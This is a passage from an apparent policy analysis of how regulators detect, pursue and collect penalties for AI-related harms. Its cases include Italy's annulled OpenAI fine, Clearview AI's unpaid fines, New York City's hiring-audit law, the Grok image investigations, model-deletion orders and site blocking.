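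It is unclear whether anyone can now punish OpenAI for the launch. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presumes that the Irish regulator will take over the case. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two specialists in data-protection law, doubt this. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, they argue that the court took the case away from Italy without holding that Ireland had power over conduct from before 2024. The data breach is the hardest part of the case to punish because the 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary legally existed.

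They also think the judgment gives other foreign AI companies a plan. A company can launch in Europe with no office there and wait to see which regulators object. If a fine looks likely, it can set up a real subsidiary in the country of its choice and get it recognized before any regulator has finished its case. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, though PPC Land (2026) notes that the court made no finding about the company's motives.

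The plan works only for a company that has no EU establishment yet, and recognition can come too late. It also puts the company under the regulator that fined Meta €1.2 billion, so it could replace a small fine with a much larger one, although under Irish law the company would owe nothing until the appeals were over. Companies that don't set up in the EU remain exposed to every national regulator there. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a newswire report. One of the company's failings was its delay in appointing the EU representative that the law requires of companies with no establishment there.

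In June 2026, the Garante could still appeal the OpenAI case to Italy's supreme court. The entry *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology regulation lists no appeal.

Italy came close to collecting its fine from OpenAI before the fine was annulled. In March 2025 the Rome court agreed to suspend the fine during the case only if OpenAI supplied a guarantee for all €15 million, under which a bank or insurer would pay as soon as the state asked. OpenAI did so in May. If it had lost, the state could have collected from the guarantor, so c would have been close to 1. If the guarantor charged 1 percent a year, the guarantee cost OpenAI about €125,000 over ten months, which may be all it paid because of the fine, apart from legal fees. Irish regulators would be more certain of collecting fines if Ireland required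 the same kind of security.

Christakis's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) called the fine the only final decision by any European data-protection authority about the launch of generative AI. He wrote that a representative of one regulator had told him its own decision on OpenAI was ready to publish. No such decision had appeared by March 2026.

Other European fines have fared better. PPC Land cites a count by Alliance Risk, a compliance firm, in which €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested. The €2.8 billion includes fines that are still being contested, such as Meta's €1.2 billion. Courts annulled the OpenAI fine and Amazon's €746 million fine in the same week, and together these make up about 11 percent of the €7.1 billion.

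### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies pictures of faces from websites and social media and lets its customers, mainly police forces, search them. It says it has more than 60 billion pictures. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK have fined it a total of roughly €100 million, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The Dutch fine was €30.5 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Clearview has paid none of the fines and contested only the British one.

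Christakis had thought Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI rather heavy, since a regulator had fined Clearview only €20 million for what he considered much worse. The comparison looks different once collection is taken into account. OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, while Clearview ignored its fines, and the four EU regulators have no obvious way to reach its assets. Nobody appealed Clearview's EU fines, so they stand in full (f = 1), but none of the money has been collected (c = 0), as with Kramer.

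The British case against Clearview has gone back and forth for five years. The ICO announced in 2021 that it intended to fine the company about £17 million. In May 2022 it imposed £7.55 million, 44 percent of that, and ordered Clearview to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal overturned both the fine and the order. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from a barristers' chambers, the tribunal accepted that the law could reach a company abroad but held that Clearview's kind of activity fell outside the law's subject matter, so the ICO had no jurisdiction.

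A higher tribunal reversed that in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK, and that working for foreign police and government agencies doesn't take the company outside British data-protection law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). It sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. Before the first tribunal could decide, Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which was due to hear the appeal from October 19 to 21, 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026).

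Even if the ICO wins there, it faces further proceedings in the first tribunal before it can try to collect £7.55 million from a company in the United States. Clearview may also worry less about the fine than about having to delete the data, which its lawyers argued could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That would explain why it is contesting the British case, but not why it has let similar bans stand in the EU.

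Because Clearview's fines have proved hard to collect, the Austrian privacy group noyb has tried pursuing the company's managers. EU law lets each country create criminal penalties for some data-protection breaches, and Austria has done so. On October 28, 2025, noyb announced that it had filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. The executives could face jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Prosecutors may not act on the complaint. But executives with no assets in Europe may still want to travel there, and a criminal case would put that at risk, which €100 million in unpaid fines has not done.

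### Who paid, and why

Most of the targets that paid, or agreed to, faced sums under half a million dollars, and most had settled. They were solvent companies with a business to protect, and fighting would probably have cost them as much as paying. Itai Tech is an exception, since nobody has explained why it paid when so many other websites ignored Ofcom. It may have found paying £55,000 easier than worrying about it.

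The defendants with suspended judgments were within the FTC's reach but had little left to take. Clearview presumably has money but keeps it out of the regulators' reach. OpenAI had money within reach but paid nothing, because it could afford lawyers who found the flaw in the Garante's authority. Freezing assets early helps in cases like the FTC's, and pursuing individuals or customers may help in cases like Clearview's. Against a company like OpenAI, a regulator mainly needs to make sure its decision is legally sound before it announces a fine.

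Agencies have done less about AI harm than the table suggests. Eight of the thirteen targets were accused of making false claims about AI or about the money that customers would earn with it. An agency can bring such a case under ordinary consumer or securities law, without showing what any model did, and some of the schemes would have worked just as well without AI. Click Profit claimed to use advanced AI, but it also claimed to have partnerships with Nike and Disney.

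That leaves five targets accused over what their AI systems did or how those systems were built: Itai Tech, Rytr, OpenAI, Clearview and Rotondo. The only money any agency is known to have received from them is £55,000 from Itai Tech, for lacking age checks. Lingo Telecom's $1 million is far larger, but it is not counted here because Lingo carried the cloned-voice calls and had no part in making them.

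Thirteen cases are too few to estimate a collection rate, and they aren't a random sample. The table may understate how often targets pay, because companies that quietly pay a small fine rarely make the news, while unpaid fines of €20 million do. It may also make the agencies look more effective than they are, because a regulator that expects trouble collecting can settle for a sum it knows the target will accept.

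## How likely a regulator is to find and pursue an AI case

The table above includes only targets that an agency detected and decided to pursue. Penalty totals don't show how many other offenders the agency missed, or how many it knew about and left alone. The formula for the expected sanction accounts for these offenders through d, the chance that the agency detects a breach, and a, the chance that it acts on a breach it has detected. "Acts" must mean starting a case that could end in a penalty, because a warning letter alone carries none.

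Some AI abuses happen in public, and the hard part is acting on them. Others stay hidden even from the people they harm, so no agency gets the chance to decide what to do about them.

### How agencies hear of a breach

Complaints depend on victims knowing that something happened and who did it, and AI can hide both. A job applicant rejected by software gets the same email as one rejected by a recruiter. A woman may never learn that a colleague has run her photograph through an "undressing" site. If she does, the picture may not show which service made it, and someone who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer leaves no record with any company. Callers who use a cloned voice can also make the call appear to come from someone else's phone number, as Steve Kramer did.

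Journalists and campaigners catch AI misuse that is public and shocking. In the winter of 2025–26 they reported that Grok, the xAI chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, was producing sexual images of real people on request. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator had not known what Grok was doing until it investigated (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A small company's tool could produce such images for years without making the news.

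Some laws make companies report on themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X has published three such reports, and none of them mentions Grok (Vergnolle 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). A company has little reason to report its own breach unless it thinks the regulator would otherwise find out, so self-reporting works best where d is already fairly high.

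An agency can also test an AI system itself. In February 2026 Ofcom announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Such tests don't depend on a victim or a reporter raising the problem, but they require staff who know what to look for.

### New York City's hiring law

The best measurement of d for an AI rule comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent "bias audit" of any automated tool they use to screen applicants or decide promotions. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

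In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department found one problem when it checked the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

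When two reviewers check the same files, the share of the second reviewer's findings that the first also made is an estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate. The department's rate is at most one in 17, or about 6 percent. The 17 are only potential violations, and one company may account for several. But if only eight were actual violations, the department would have caught at most one in eight.

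The sample also makes the department's record look better than it is. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published a bias audit, and that the department took their names from lists by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that ignored the law could not be on those lists. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study, found that of 391 employers, 18 had posted bias audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, since many may have had no automated hiring tool. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgment. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have the last word and publish nothing,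 and an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law.

The department also received very few complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen none even if non-compliance were widespread, because it heard from almost nobody and missed most of the problems in the cases it did review.

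An employer that breaks the law for a year faces at most $1,500 × 365, or $547,500, for a single continuing violation. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an applicant complains, which is an invented figure. A quarter of complaints get through, as in the auditors' calls, and the department recognizes one violation in 17. Then

d = 0.05 × 0.25 × 1/17 = 0.07 percent

and the expected penalty is about $400, even if the department pursues every violation it recognizes and collects the maximum. Obeying the law almost certainly costs more than that.

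Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office, whose help it had hardly used. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found. Those steps would probably have raised d the most.

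Cunningham and Witt (2026), two law firm lawyers, warn employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* not to mistake quiet enforcement for low exposure. Changes at the department since the audit support their warning. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden. WilmerHale's client note *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, that the department has a new research and analytics division, and that Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The department is probably catching more than one violation in 17 now, but nobody has repeated the test.

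### The Take It Down Act

The FTC's newest power over AI harm also depends mainly on complaints. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Platforms must let people request removal and take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints the same day.

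Under the Act, a violation counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, even for a first offense. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a site that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million.

The FTC had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools and appeared to have no process for removal requests. In the letter, the FTC (2026) told recipients that it had not formally determined that they had broken the law, and asked them to get in touch within 48 hours about how they planned to comply.

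The FTC does not appear to have filed a penalty case under the Act in the six and a half months since then. It has been trying to encourage more complaints. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September notice, asks victims to report platforms that have not acted after 48 hours. FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) advertises a December session for librarians, who the agency hopes will pass the information on. For the FTC to learn of a breach from a complaint, a victim has to find the image, send a valid request, wait two days and then know to complain to a federal agency, and many will not complete all of these steps.

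For the 12 nudify companies, though, d is 1, because FTC staff had looked at their sites and believed they were in breach. Only a is in doubt. Six months is not long for an FTC investigation, which the agency normally keeps confidential, and the FTC usually has to offer a penalty case to the Justice Department first. Some of the companies may also have complied, which would be easy. The Act requires platforms to remove images on request but doesn't forbid making them, so a nudify site could add a request form, respond promptly and keep generating nude images of people. A company whose site only returns the altered picture to the user who ordered it may also argue that the Act doesn't cover it, because the Act applies to platforms that host user content or regularly publish such images.

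Other parts of the government have moved faster. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure takes a site offline even if no one can find the owner or the owner's money, so it probably deters an anonymous operator more than a $53,088 penalty would.

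### The Grok investigations

Misuse of Grok was also easy to detect, because users asked for the images in public posts on X and Grok answered in public. With a photograph and a few words, they could have the chatbot undress a stranger or a child in an image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualized children, and Vergnolle treats that figure as a minimum.

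Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. On January 26, the European Commission announced its own proceeding, which is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The German broadcaster DW cited reports that the EU had delayed the start. The ICO began investigating both X and xAI on February 3. Ireland's regulator had already taken X to court in 2024 over the data it used to train Grok.

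Britain's Online Safety Act has a large gap in its coverage of AI chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. Even then, an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet usually falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with each other. Ofcom could therefore investigate what X did about the images on its network, but not the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. The chance of Ofcom pursuing that conduct was zero, regardless of public outcry. The ICO could still look at it, because its investigation covers how xAI developed and deployed Grok.

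On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case further. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that some users who had not proved they were adults could still reach pornography that X had placed behind age checks. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its work on X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any finding, to concentrate on the duties about illegal content, which it said would let the case move in a timely way. The flaw X fixed was not directly related to the Grok images that prompted the investigation.

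As of early December, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice setting out the breaches it believes it can prove. X can respond to such a notice before any final decision. The Commission had not decided its case either. Two other proceedings under the Digital Services Act give an idea of the Commission's usual pace.

| Proceeding | Opened | Position in early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
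| Ofcom on X and Grok | January 12, 2026 | Open, no provisional notice | Almost 11 months so far |
| Commission on X and Grok | January 26, 2026 | Undecided | Just over 10 months so far |
| Commission on X's blue checkmarks and transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, now before an EU court | Two years to the fine |
| Commission on Meta's scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings on December 3, 2026 | More than 31 months to that stage |

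The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out only preliminary findings, which Meta can now answer. If the Grok case moves as fast as the one over X's checkmarks, a fine would come in early 2028. An appeal could then delay payment by years.

### Is the delay justified?

Vergnolle argues that Europe needed to enforce its existing rules more than it needed new ones, such as the ban on nudification tools that took effect in the EU that week. On her reading, Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to include it in its annual risk assessments. X left it out. In one report X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Vergnolle asks what regulators will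 manage on disinformation or addictive design if they cannot get results on content that is so plainly illegal.

Her strongest evidence is the missing chapter in X's reports. The Commission could have asked X about the omission before the scandal, without waiting for a victim or a newspaper. But enforcing the old rules would not have been enough everywhere. Ofcom could not have pursued the standalone Grok app's illegal images under a law that doesn't cover them.

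Regulators respond that they lose cases when they rush. Ofcom says that investigations typically take months because it has to demand information formally and let the company respond, and that a fair process produces decisions that "stick". Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom had first needed to write codes of practice to judge companies by, and that it would not take "stupid" risks in important cases.

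Court rulings give regulators some reason to take their time. Courts annulled Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator skipped one step in its reasoning, and Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI over jurisdiction. If a regulator keeps 80 percent of a fine on average after a careful three-year case, but only 50 percent after a rushed 18-month one, then at an interest rate of 10 percent the careful fine is worth 60 percent of the announced sum today (0.8 / 1.1³) and the rushed one 43 percent (0.5 / 1.1^1.5). In this example, the regulator loses less from the delay than from the higher risk of annulment.

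That calculation covers only the fine, not the people harmed during the case or the effect on other companies of watching a regulator spend a year on a widely known scandal. It also assumes that the regulator uses the extra time to make its decision sound. X told Ofcom early on that it had taken measures against the images, which made the wait less dangerous than it would be with a company that refused to change anything.

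### Staff, money and politics

Ofcom has about 450 people working on online safety, which it did not regulate a few years ago. Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom as a whole is not too big, but that it needs more resources for online safety, particularly for the government's planned social media ban for children. In the week he testified, Ofcom had two lawyers in court against 50 for Meta, TikTok and X. Each new investigation draws on the same limited staff, so a company's chance of being investigated depends partly on how strongly other companies contest their cases.

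The FTC's staff is spread more thinly. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. The agency requested roughly $384 million for the 2026 fiscal year, some $42 million less than the year before. Its staff police mergers and consumer fraud across most of the American economy, and must also enforce the Take It Down Act.

Politics can lower the chance that a regulator pursues a case, even if its staff and legal powers stay the same. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also asked the FTC to review past orders and, where appropriate, change or drop them. The agency set aside its order against Rytr that December. If the FTC closed investigations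 without announcing it, there would be no public record of them.

The FTC has continued to act on AI since the plan. It settled with Air AI over false earnings claims and made a show of enforcing the Take It Down Act, which the First Lady had championed. Companies that lie about their AI products or host nonconsensual sexual images still have reason to worry. The plan has most plausibly lowered the risk of enforcement for companies whose tools merely make it easy for customers to do harm, which was the theory behind the Rytr case.

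Foreign governments can also press a regulator to hold back. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the €120 million fine, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026, Associated Press). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its position. Officials deciding what to do about Grok nonetheless know that a fine may bring a dispute with the US government as well as with X, which gives them reason to build the case carefully but also to delay finishing it.

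### Estimating d and a

A rough estimate for a particular company and breach can start from these checks.

- Ask who would notice the breach, and whether that person could name the company behind it. If nobody outside the company could, ignore complaints and count only inspections, leaks and the company's own reports.

- Test the complaint route. The New York auditors learned a great deal from a few phone calls, and anyone can call a helpline or look for the right form on an agency's website.

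- Work out the yearly chance that an inspection finds the breach. An agency that inspects 30 of the 3,000 companies it oversees each year, and spots half the violations in those it inspects, has a 0.5 percent chance of catching any one violator.

- Allow for how long the breach lasts. If the yearly chance of detection is q, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 5 percent a year, an employer that uses an unlawful hiring tool for four years has a 19 percent chance of being found. A one-night robocall campaign offers far fewer chances to catch the caller.

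- Read the law's definitions before estimating a. If the law leaves out the conduct, a is zero for that regulator, but another regulator may have a law that fits.

- Divide the formal cases that the agency opened in the last few years by the credible reports it received about similar conduct. Leave out warning letters. If a case needs another department's approval before the agency can file it, include the chance of a refusal. The Justice Department's reluctance to sue over unpaid FCC orders belongs in c, so counting it here as well would make the threat look too weak.

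- Don't treat an open case as a failure until it has taken longer than similar ones. Ten months without a decision means little at the Commission, where two years is normal.

- Adjust for who runs the agency now and what they have recently dropped. For the FTC, use a higher a for false claims about AI than for a tool that customers misuse.

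## Sanctions other than fines

Instead of fining a company for a breach, a regulator can order it to suspend a service, bar its owners from an industry or make it destroy a model. Some regulators can also ask a court to make other businesses cut off a website. The effect of these sanctions depends on whether the company obeys and, if it doesn't, whether the regulator can reach someone else who will, rather than on the collection rate, c.

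Delay makes a fine cheaper but a suspension more expensive. If a regulator suspends a service that earns €2 million a month, the company loses €2 million by fixing the problem in a month and €48 million by contesting the suspension for two years, unless a court lifts it sooner.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. It restored access a few weeks later, after meeting the regulator's demands, according to Security Affairs' *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and added an age check. By contrast, the Garante's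 fine over the same launch came about 20 months after the order, and a court then annulled it.

The changes were easy for OpenAI to make. Once the ban ended and Italian users were back, the company had much less to lose by neglecting the publicity campaign that the Garante had also demanded.

The ban also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for getting around blocks, so the ban did not fully cut off access.

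In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, requiring the two companies behind it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The companies had told the regulator, in reply to its questions, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Garante also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was permanent. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, thought it was, while the German blog datenschutz notizen thought it would last until the Garante finished investigating. The order was still in force in March 2026.

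The Italian order binds the two companies, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so an Italian firm can still run one on its own computers. Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market is therefore a little too strong. Running the model locally is no problem for a data-protection authority, since the data never reaches DeepSeek, but it would be a serious one for a regulator worried about what the model itself can do.

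OpenAI wanted its Italian users back enough to accept the Garante's terms, and DeepSeek apparently did not. If DeepSeek ignored the order, the Garante could threaten administrative and criminal sanctions, but it would have the same trouble enforcing them as regulators have had collecting fines from Clearview. App stores' cooperation may matter more. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order.

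### Ireland and the training of Grok and Meta's models

Ireland's DPC has interrupted two companies' plans to train AI on Europeans' posts, and fined neither. Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, but agreed to pause in June 2024 after lengthy talks with the DPC. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, and the board adopted one that December.

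Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for users to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter its models' output. Cross-Border Data Forum says these conditions were very different from Meta's original proposal. Even so, Meta got most of what it wanted, because it can train on adults' public posts unless they object. Because of the pause, users in the EU had to wait until March 2025 for Meta's AI assistant.

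The DPC was tougher with X. In August 2024 it urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop the company from using EU users' public posts to train Grok. No lead authority had used such powers against AI before. X agreed to a permanent suspension, but only for posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1, and the case ended in September. This did not settle whether X could use later posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

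Orders like these work best on a company that has European offices and announces its plans. Meta had told users what it intended to do, so the DPC could step in before the training started. When a developer quietly copies posts from abroad, the regulator has no announced plan to pause. Once a company has trained a model, cutting off new data does not change that model.

### Destroying models

The FTC uses a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to delete any model it built with improperly obtained data, as well as the data itself.

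An early example is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data it had extracted and any models it had developed with them. It had to destroy the models within 90 days and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

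In December 2023 the FTC imposed a similar duty on Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face-recognition system had falsely identified customers as shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that held them to do the same.

There is little evidence that either company lost anything valuable. Everalbum had closed its app in 2020 and was selling face recognition under the name Paravision. It said Paravision's newest model used none of the app's photos. Rite Aid had switched off its system in 2020. There appears to be no public record of anyone outside either company checking the deletions. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from a server, but not that nobody kept a copy. The FTC relies mainly on the threat of prosecution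 for lying in a sworn statement.

In principle, having to delete its model could deter a start-up that has no money to pay a fine, because the model may be the most valuable thing it owns. Suppose a company saves $2 million by training a model worth $40 million on data it had no right to use, and the FTC catches one such company in ten. If the FTC made it delete the model immediately, the expected loss would be $4 million, more than the company saved. But if the case takes two years and the model loses half its value each year, the model is worth only $10 million by the time it is deleted, so the expected loss falls to $1 million and the company can still expect to profit from the breach.

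Deletion can also be too harsh to use. If improper data made up 1 percent of the training set, destroying the model would punish the developer for the 99 percent it used properly and take a working product away from its customers. The FTC does not appear to have ordered a leading developer to delete a large language model. Such an order would also achieve little if the company had already released the model for anyone to download.

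### Bans on people and lines of business

The Rite Aid order also barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years later. When a regulator bans one technology, a company loses only what it would have gained by using it, and Rite Aid had already stopped using face recognition.

The ban on Air AI's operators is likely to cost them more than their $50,000 payment. They can no longer sell or market any business opportunity, and they can't make earnings claims without evidence, according to the FTC. If one of them could have made $1 million a year for ten years from selling business opportunities, obeying the ban would cost him about $6.1 million in today's money at an interest rate of 10 percent, more than 100 times the payment.

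Violating a ban in one of the FTC's own orders can bring civil penalties, while violating a court-ordered ban, like Air AI's, is contempt of court. The judge can then order the violator to compensate customers, which avoids the limits the Supreme Court placed on the FTC's refund powers in 2021. Prosecutors can also seek prison time.

The best-known example is the television salesman Kevin Trudeau, who accepted a ban on most infomercials in a 2004 settlement with the FTC, with an exception for books that he described truthfully. He then misrepresented a diet book. A judge ordered him to pay more than $37 million, and in 2014 another judge sentenced him to ten years in prison for criminal contempt. Unlike the payment order, the prison sentence did not depend on collecting money from him. But the government still had to notice the breach, which his television appearances made easier, and spend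 years pursuing it.

Bans are best suited to people who trade under their own names. They do little to stop someone who works through a relative's company, and nothing to stop new fraudsters. They do very little harm to lawful customers, because Air AI's operators, for example, may still sell honest software. But a ban on a whole product line would harm honest customers who relied on the product.

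### Cutting off access

When a company won't obey, a regulator can target the businesses that company relies on. Section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom ask a court to restrict a site's dealings with suppliers, such as payment firms and advertising services. Section 146 lets Ofcom ask for an order making internet providers or app stores block access to the site. Ofcom must first show that an order against suppliers has not prevented significant harm in the UK, or probably would not.

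Ofcom does not appear to have obtained either kind of order against an AI service. In January 2026 its officials said they could still ask a court to block X over Grok but would have to clear a high bar (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*). A block would cut off everyone in Britain who uses X lawfully, and X knows that a court would weigh this.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the Grok chatbot that month without waiting for a long investigation (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). Indonesia restored access about three weeks later (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026), on condition of government oversight and after a promise of technical safeguards (Business Today, 2026). X had also restricted some of Grok's image features, but it was under pressure from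 many governments at once, so these concessions can't be attributed to the Indonesian block alone. The block evidently won a promise faster than Ofcom's procedure has produced a finding, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI images of celebrities still on the platform.

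Small foreign sites threatened with a block often shut out British visitors themselves, which is known as geoblocking. Itai Tech, the "nudification" company that paid Ofcom £55,000, did this, as did several file-sharing sites, according to the law firm Linklaters. Geoblocking takes a site out of the Act's scope but protects people only partly. British users can still get in with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location, and a nudification site can still make nude images from photographs of British women for customers elsewhere.

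Ofcom's first Online Safety Act investigation did not involve AI, but it shows how far Ofcom's power to seek a block extends. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to seek a block. The forum had introduced a geoblock, but registered British users could still log in without a VPN. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) reports that the provider closed that gap after the warning. That ended the breach, so Ofcom could no longer apply for a block. It considered asking for an order that would take effect if the geoblock were removed, but the Act does not provide for one. The fine remained unpaid after its June deadline.

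The threat worked as a sanction should, since the provider shut out most British users to avoid it. But the provider could also end the threat whenever it liked, and Ofcom would have to start again if the site reopened. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament allow advance orders against sites that could easily return, and orders that automatically cover copies of a blocked site. He also suggests making interim orders easier to get, because they currently need about as much evidence as full ones.

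Stronger powers would also carry a higher risk of blocking lawful material. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that critics already blame the Act for the removal of lawful posts and for a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. Such forums have few resources to fight an urgent order. Lawful users would lose little, however, from the blocking of a site whose main product is nude pictures of people who never agreed to them.

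Payment firms sometimes act without an order. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, lost its card processor over explicit content. The same month it banned models designed to imitate real people. Payment firms can act against a site faster than a court can, but the site's users have no right to a hearing, and the site may switch to cryptocurrency. A person running a downloaded model at home doesn't need a payment firm or a web host.

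### Damage to reputation

Economists use share prices to measure how much an announcement costs a company in lost customers and investors. They estimate how the shares would normally have moved with the market, and treat any extra fall when the news breaks as investors' estimate of the total cost. They then subtract the fines and other legal costs, and the remainder is the reputational loss.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measures how companies' share prices moved over the three days around the announcement of a penalty by British financial regulators. Conditions for this were unusually good because, between 2001 and 2011, the regulators announced a case only once, after they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty at the same time. The study started with 341 cases and excluded those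 that involved individuals or unlisted companies, and those in which news had leaked or other events might have moved the shares, which left 40.

| Average, as a share of company value | All 40 cases | 26 cases that harmed customers or investors | 14 cases that harmed others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
| Fine | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
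| Compensation | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0 |
| Loss beyond these payments | 1.41% | 2.31% | None |

On these averages, a company worth £1 billion would lose £16.8 million in value, of which £1.5 million would be the fine and £1.2 million compensation. The remaining £14.1 million would be the reputational loss, about nine times the fine (the ratio the paper reports) but only about five times the fine and compensation together.

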